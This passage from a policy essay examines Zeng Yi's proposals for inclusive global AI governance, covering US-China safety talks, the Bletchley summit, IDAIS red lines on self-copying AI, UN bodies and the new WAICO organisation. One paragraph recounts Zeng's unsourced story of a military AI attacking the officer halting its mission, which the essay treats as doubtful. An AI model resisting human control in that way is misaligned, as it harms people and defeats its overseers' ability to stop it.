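| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The risks column gives some support to the 2020 claim that fundamental disagreement is rarer than people think. Privacy is the exception, which is awkward for Zeng because in his 2025 lecture he gave a technical standard for privacy protection as his example of a specific solution. There is less agreement on what to do about the risks.

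Chinese and American officials both worry that AI could help someone make chemical weapons, but their governments could both promise to test for this risk and learn quite different things. A Chinese state-linked institute that tests models listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. Its testers check whether a model produces forbidden text, while the American approach is to measure how much easier the model makes it to build the weapon.

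A subject that concerns both countries must also be safe to share. Both fear AI that writes malicious software, but a detailed test of how well a model attacks computers could help a rival improve its own model. Labels for AI-generated content and methods for testing reliability are better candidates because officials in both countries want them and they reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

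They also do little about the danger that worries Zeng most. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much more in American ones. The subjects easiest to separate from the rivalry tend to have the least to do with superintelligence.

The comparison is also dated. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later repealed. Vice President JD Vance has since dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The Chinese side has also moved towards discussing the risk of losing control of AI more openly.

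### Where Zeng and Beijing part

Zeng and his government both want the UN at the centre of AI governance and object to exclusive groups of countries. They differ over whether anyone should stop building certain kinds of AI.

In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He explained why to Shen (2023), in *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), an interview for a Shanghai newspaper. He said companies were rushing into large models, but few explained how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months would be better than no preparation but too short, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

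That May he also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then presented both appeals mildly to Chinese readers. In his part of *AI会灭绝人类?* ("Will AI wipe out humanity?"), by Zeng, Chen and Li, he wrote that both were meant to find a steadier way to develop AI, not to hinder it.

The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Zeng told the Sanders panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed it. He added that he was not against powerful AI, only against its current design. He does not seem to have lost standing at home for supporting a ban. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed a dialogue with him titled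 *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

Beijing's view of slowing AI development became clear in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities. In *AI发展须降速？* ("Must AI development slow down?"), written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) reports that Amodei proposed independent assessors for frontier companies, joint limits on the speed of development, and international coordination that allows for the difficulty of checking compliance.

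Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China and to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely in foreign data centres. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on the pace of AI while trying to widen the American lead. Trump also rejected a slowdown, for different reasons, and called talk of an AI takeover a hoax.

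Zeng does not appear to have commented publicly on this dispute, and his signatures do not show what he would say. He could support a ban on superintelligence and still share Xiang's objection, because a ban would bind both countries while chip controls hold back only one.

Zeng would find it harder to agree with Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, who told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao would restrict only systems able to exceed their original design or change their own goals. Those restrictions might well cover a superintelligence. But the 2025 statement requires broad agreement that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, whereas Gao would allow development by default.

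Official Chinese language on the danger of AI has moved closer to Zeng's. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatens human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

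### Talks and chip controls at the end of 2026

The US and Chinese governments, whose officials met in Geneva in 2024 under Biden, are talking about AI again. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent, who had attacked Sanders for his Chinese guests in April, said the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds little detail. Brookings' announcement of a discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents as moving forward.

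Huang Jingyang, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects little more than this. In a 2026 Huxiu interview, *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环*, he argues that binding limits are unlikely because compliance is hard to check and neither country wants to give up control of its technology. He thinks voluntary notices of misuse and abnormal incidents are possible, as are exchanges between scientists. Only the exchanges match what Zeng and his co-authors recommended in 2020, and all of these measures together fall far short of the ban Zeng called for in 2025.

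Meanwhile the United States has tightened its chip controls. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

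## Bletchley, the United Nations and inclusive governance

Zeng wants every country to take part in governing AI, but most of the forums where he has argued for this have been small. The first important one was the UN Security Council, which has 15 members.

### The Security Council, July 2023

Britain held the UN Security Council's presidency in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first debate on AI. Two outsiders, Zeng and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, briefed the members. Zeng offered what he called his "personal view", according to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

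He told the members that AI could cause human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, AI systems can exploit human weaknesses, and nobody has found a way to protect people from that. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and he said finding one may take decades. He also speaks of AI "replacing" humankind in the version his centre published a day later, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), which MIRI quotes.

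Many researchers share the long-term worry. The near-term argument is incomplete, because manipulation could do enormous damage and still leave most people alive. Zeng came closest to completing it when he said that AI should not negotiate between governments because it might amplify deception and distrust. Distrust between nuclear powers could lead to a catastrophic war, but he did not make that link.

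Zeng wanted people always to make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and to keep "adequate, effective and responsible" control of every weapon that uses AI. He added that operators must not suffer cognitive overload. An officer with the authority to refuse a machine's recommendations has no time to consider them if dozens arrive each minute. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also urged at the meeting that humans never give up control of nuclear weapons.

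Zeng has since argued for human control using a doubtful example. In his November 2025 lecture at Peking University, which Yenching Academy summarised, he described a "true case" in which a military AI tried to attack the officer who was stopping its mission. He gave no source. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a very similar story about a drone, then withdrew it, explaining that it was a thought experiment.

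Zeng asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts would agree on scientific questions more easily than diplomats, and could then advise the members. Clark asked governments to learn to test AI systems first, and warned against grand policy ideas that weren't based on measurements.

The Council adopted no resolution that day and does not appear to have created the group, which would have needed the consent of governments that already disagreed about the danger. Reuters' *China says AI should not become runaway horse* reports that China's ambassador compared AI to a "runaway horse", while the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people. Guterres used the meeting to announce the advisory body that Zeng joined in October.

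### Inviting China to Bletchley

Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was also by invitation. The government at first described it as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, and then had to defend inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) points out that British policy papers called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and that Britain had shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network.

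Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, criticised the invitation. Rishi Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). A week before the summit, he still could not promise that anyone from China would come (Reuters, *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*).

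Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also sent representatives, as did Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that published an account of the summit in *AI Safety in China #4*. Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say. He also defended the open release of models and said that all nations have the right to develop AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Wu was alluding to American chip controls in this last remark.

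### Zeng's roundtable

Zeng chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI, one of eight held on the first day. The UK government consulted the chairs before summarising the discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), so the conclusions are the group's and not Zeng's alone.

The participants agreed that AI systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and that growing investment would very likely bring more surprises. Models can also connect to other systems in more combinations than a developer can foresee before release. The group wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, and not to rush the tests even if the benefits looked large. They thought governments and companies should share evaluation tools, but warned that good tools would not remove the risk.

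The group saw benefits in openness for research, but its most pointed conclusion was that nobody can withdraw an open model once it turns out to be dangerous. This is in tension with Wu's defence of open release on the same day. The tension has since grown, as Zeng's own index showed that half of the influential open models came from China.

Participants in another roundtable, on loss of control, expressed less alarm than Zeng had at the Security Council. They concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. But they accepted that governments might need to restrict, or even pause, some frontier development.

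### What the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They recognised that frontier AI carries serious risks and resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on its safety and to keep talking. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls this a landmark. But the signatories accepted no limits on what they could build and no duty to test models or allow outside inspection. Robert Trager, an Oxford AI governance researcher, said in the University of Oxford's *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that the text was "short on details" about how countries would cooperate.

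A smaller group of eleven government signatories and eight companies went further and agreed to work together on testing new models before release, according to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic’* (2023). China was not among them. The agreement was voluntary and might have had little force, but it specified an action that the participants would take.

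This is the best evidence from Bletchley against Zeng's model, since the countries that already trusted each other agreed on more. However, their agreement did nothing about Chinese AI systems. A small group can move quickly on the systems its own members build, but it has to talk to other developers to make their systems safer.

Zeng himself seemed to accept that a small group might have to start. Just before the summit he signed an open letter asking the participants to set up a working group on an AI safety treaty. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) gives its main proposals:

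- a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any one model
- a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre
- a commission to monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material

*Urging an International AI Treaty* explains that the computing limit would fall over time because better algorithms need less computing for the same ability. Zeng wanted global action "starting from AI major powers". The summit did not set up the working group.

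### The statement from Oxford

Just before the summit, the press reported that several of the Chinese academics attending it had signed a warning that AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" within decades. This was the first IDAIS statement, known as IDAIS-Oxford, and Zeng signed it. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). A LessWrong post with the same title reproduces the text beside extracts from the press report, which names Andrew Yao as a signatory and lists the statement's demands for registration, audits, shutdown procedures and safety spending.

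The press made the statement sound both more Chinese and more definite than it was. Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it too. The signatories wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk, and asked for an international "coordination process", which the press turned into a regulatory body. They made four main demands:

- Governments should register every model above a set level of ability, including open-source copies and models built from them.
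- Governments should monitor large data centres and track incidents, and developers should submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments.
- A system that crosses an agreed red line should be shut down at once, with all its copies, and developers should show regulators in advance that their most advanced systems will not cross one.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

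No government can find and delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, a problem that Zeng's roundtable raised a day after the statement came out. The demand to shut down all copies therefore implies that developers should not openly release models that might cross a red line, though the signatories did not say so.

The English text also calls AI safety "a global public good", ten months before the Venice statement made the phrase its theme. The Chinese text uses 全球的共同利益, roughly "a common interest of the whole world". A Chinese reader would gather that everybody benefits from safety, but not that it is non-rival and non-excludable.

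*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper from the same month, is easy to confuse with the statement because both call for a third of research budgets. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were among its authors, but Zeng was not.

### Red lines in Beijing

The scientists met again in Beijing in March 2024 and worked out what the red lines should be. The red lines included AI that copies or improves itself and AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* also lists cyberattacks, and reports that the scientists compared the cooperation they wanted to Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear conflict.

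The participant list *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Zeng as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but not at Shanghai in 2025. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology. Its signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

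These meetings have produced more specific demands than any gathering of governments that Zeng has attended. Scientists can agree on more because their agreements bind nobody. The scientists are also a narrow group. Every affiliation on the Oxford list is North American, European or Chinese, so the list has no institution from the poorer countries Zeng says he wants to include.

### One forum, many agreements

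The UN advisory body measured this exclusion in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including Bletchley, and found that 118 countries had joined none. The body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help countries build capacity, a framework for data, and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. Zeng was one of many members, so the report is evidence of what he could accept, which may differ from what he would have written alone.

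In his 2025 lecture he called the UN the only legitimate institution in which all countries have fair representation. He conceded that it is inefficient and short of resources, and he wanted it to coordinate other efforts, not replace them. This partly answers the complaint that the UN is slow, because governments could reach agreements elsewhere and bring them to the UN later. It does not help if the UN is the only place where the United States and China are both willing to negotiate, or if an emergency leaves no time.

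Capacity building means helping countries gain the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Zeng called it a strategic necessity for every country and said richer countries have a duty to help. It fits his argument about safety, since a regulator without trained staff cannot check a model or respond to an accident. It also gives governments with no frontier laboratories a reason to take part in AI governance, because many of them care more about bringing the benefits of AI to hospitals and schools than about the dangers of superintelligence.

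He also wants countries to store the data used by AI systems within their borders. He argued that 90% of the content in language models is in English and that systems such as ChatGPT therefore cannot represent local values. Storing data at home is a poor remedy for this. If Kenya kept all its Swahili text in the country, foreign models would learn even less Swahili. A Kenyan developer could train a better local model on the text, but only with enough money and computing power, so the argument for local storage depends on capacity building.

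Zeng led a report for the World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of his 2020 paper on mistrust. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The platform would set standards, share warnings about risks and have some authority to oversee compliance. Countries would take on binding duties gradually, through treaties.

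The proposed arrangements are modelled on existing bodies. Scientists would assess the evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and governments would report dangerous incidents to one another as they report nuclear accidents. In a crisis, several countries together could suspend an experiment, halt the release of a model or freeze financial flows. Experts would continue to handle routine questions, while ministers or heads of government would handle serious ones.

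This looks like the single system that Zeng advised against in his lecture, where he asked for agreement on specific solutions instead. The two approaches can be compatible if the UN provides one forum in which countries make many separate agreements. A government could then join an agreement on reporting incidents but not one on data. The drawback is that a country could also stay out of whichever agreement covered its own most dangerous work.

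### National control against common standards

Zeng and colleagues want countries to recognise one another's technical standards. If Brazil tested a model and certified it as safe, for example, Indonesia would accept the certificate without repeating the test. The two countries could keep their data at home, because only the test method and the result would cross the border.

But Indonesia would have to trust Brazil's testers. To check their work, it might want to see the model, the test questions and records of past failures, but a government that insists on controlling its data could refuse to share them. The two countries would also have to agree on what "safe" means, and a certificate that a model does not slander the Communist Party would be of little use to either. Shared tests for narrow dangers, such as help with making a virus, avoid more of these problems than a general safety certificate.

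Capacity building conflicts with controlling the most dangerous systems, because as more countries get large data centres, there are more places where someone could train a dangerous model. The treaty letter that Zeng signed in 2023 suggests a way to reconcile these aims. A limit on the computing power used to train one model would still let many countries have data centres that run smaller models, though someone would have to inspect the data centres.

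A third difficulty is deciding which countries take on which duties. Zeng and colleagues would assign duties according to a country's level of development, technical capacity and existing institutions, as climate agreements do. The UN climate convention treats China as a developing country. If an AI treaty copied that classification, China could claim lighter duties than Portugal despite being one of the two leading AI powers. Technical capacity would be a much better test, since it would put the heaviest duties on the countries able to build a superintelligence.

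The same report criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as products of zero-sum thinking, and says they have not stopped AI from spreading. This is the closest Zeng has come to attacking US chip policy under his own name. He may not have written the passage, however, because dozens of people contributed to the report, including staff of Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and the telecoms company ZTE.

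### How far the model serves Beijing

China had adopted much of the same programme two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI reports that on 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, more say for developing countries and discussion of an international institution within the UN. China has good relations with many developing countries, and each of them has as many votes in the General Assembly as the United States. A UN forum would therefore suit China better than a group of rich democracies.

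Chinese participation in safety talks can also serve diplomatic purposes, as the government's reasons for backing CnAISDA suggest. Drexel told Henshall that joining such talks might at least give China time to develop its own AI. He also said American diplomats often complain that China uses shared problems such as climate change as bargaining chips in its wider rivalry with Washington.

None of this makes the inclusive model wrong. The 118 countries outside the main initiatives have a real grievance, whoever takes it up, and Zeng had already asked the Security Council for a central UN role three months before Xi's announcement. A better test of China's commitment to inclusion is whether it would let an inclusive body inspect Chinese laboratories. Zeng and colleagues propose oversight in general terms, but Beijing has not offered it.

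### The new bodies of 2025 and 2026

The UN has carried out some of its advisory body's recommendations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is an annual meeting open to all member states, and the Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026, three years after Guterres announced the advisory body.

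Membership of these bodies is close to what Zeng wants, but they have none of the authority that he and his colleagues call for. They cannot inspect a laboratory or delay a release. Their remit also excludes military AI, so they cannot take up his demand about nuclear weapons. They are unlikely to gain more authority soon, because the United States opposes it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

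China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly". The plan included training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that the proposal failed to win formal approval in 2025.

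On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), bringing the total to at least 36.

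WAICO suits the capacity-building part of Zeng's model. Many of its members are developing countries that had no say at Bletchley, and China can offer them models and engineers. WAICO is much less suited to controlling frontier AI, because the United States has not joined and most members other than China have no frontier developers.

It also fits poorly with his view that only the UN can fairly represent every country. Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is an independent organisation and does not answer to the General Assembly. The conference that followed drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and Shanghai's vice-mayor called it "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). If WAICO brings its members' agreements to the UN, it could do the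 preparatory work that Zeng's model leaves to other forums. If it writes rules mainly for its own members, it will be another of the separate clubs he has complained about, although this one includes China.
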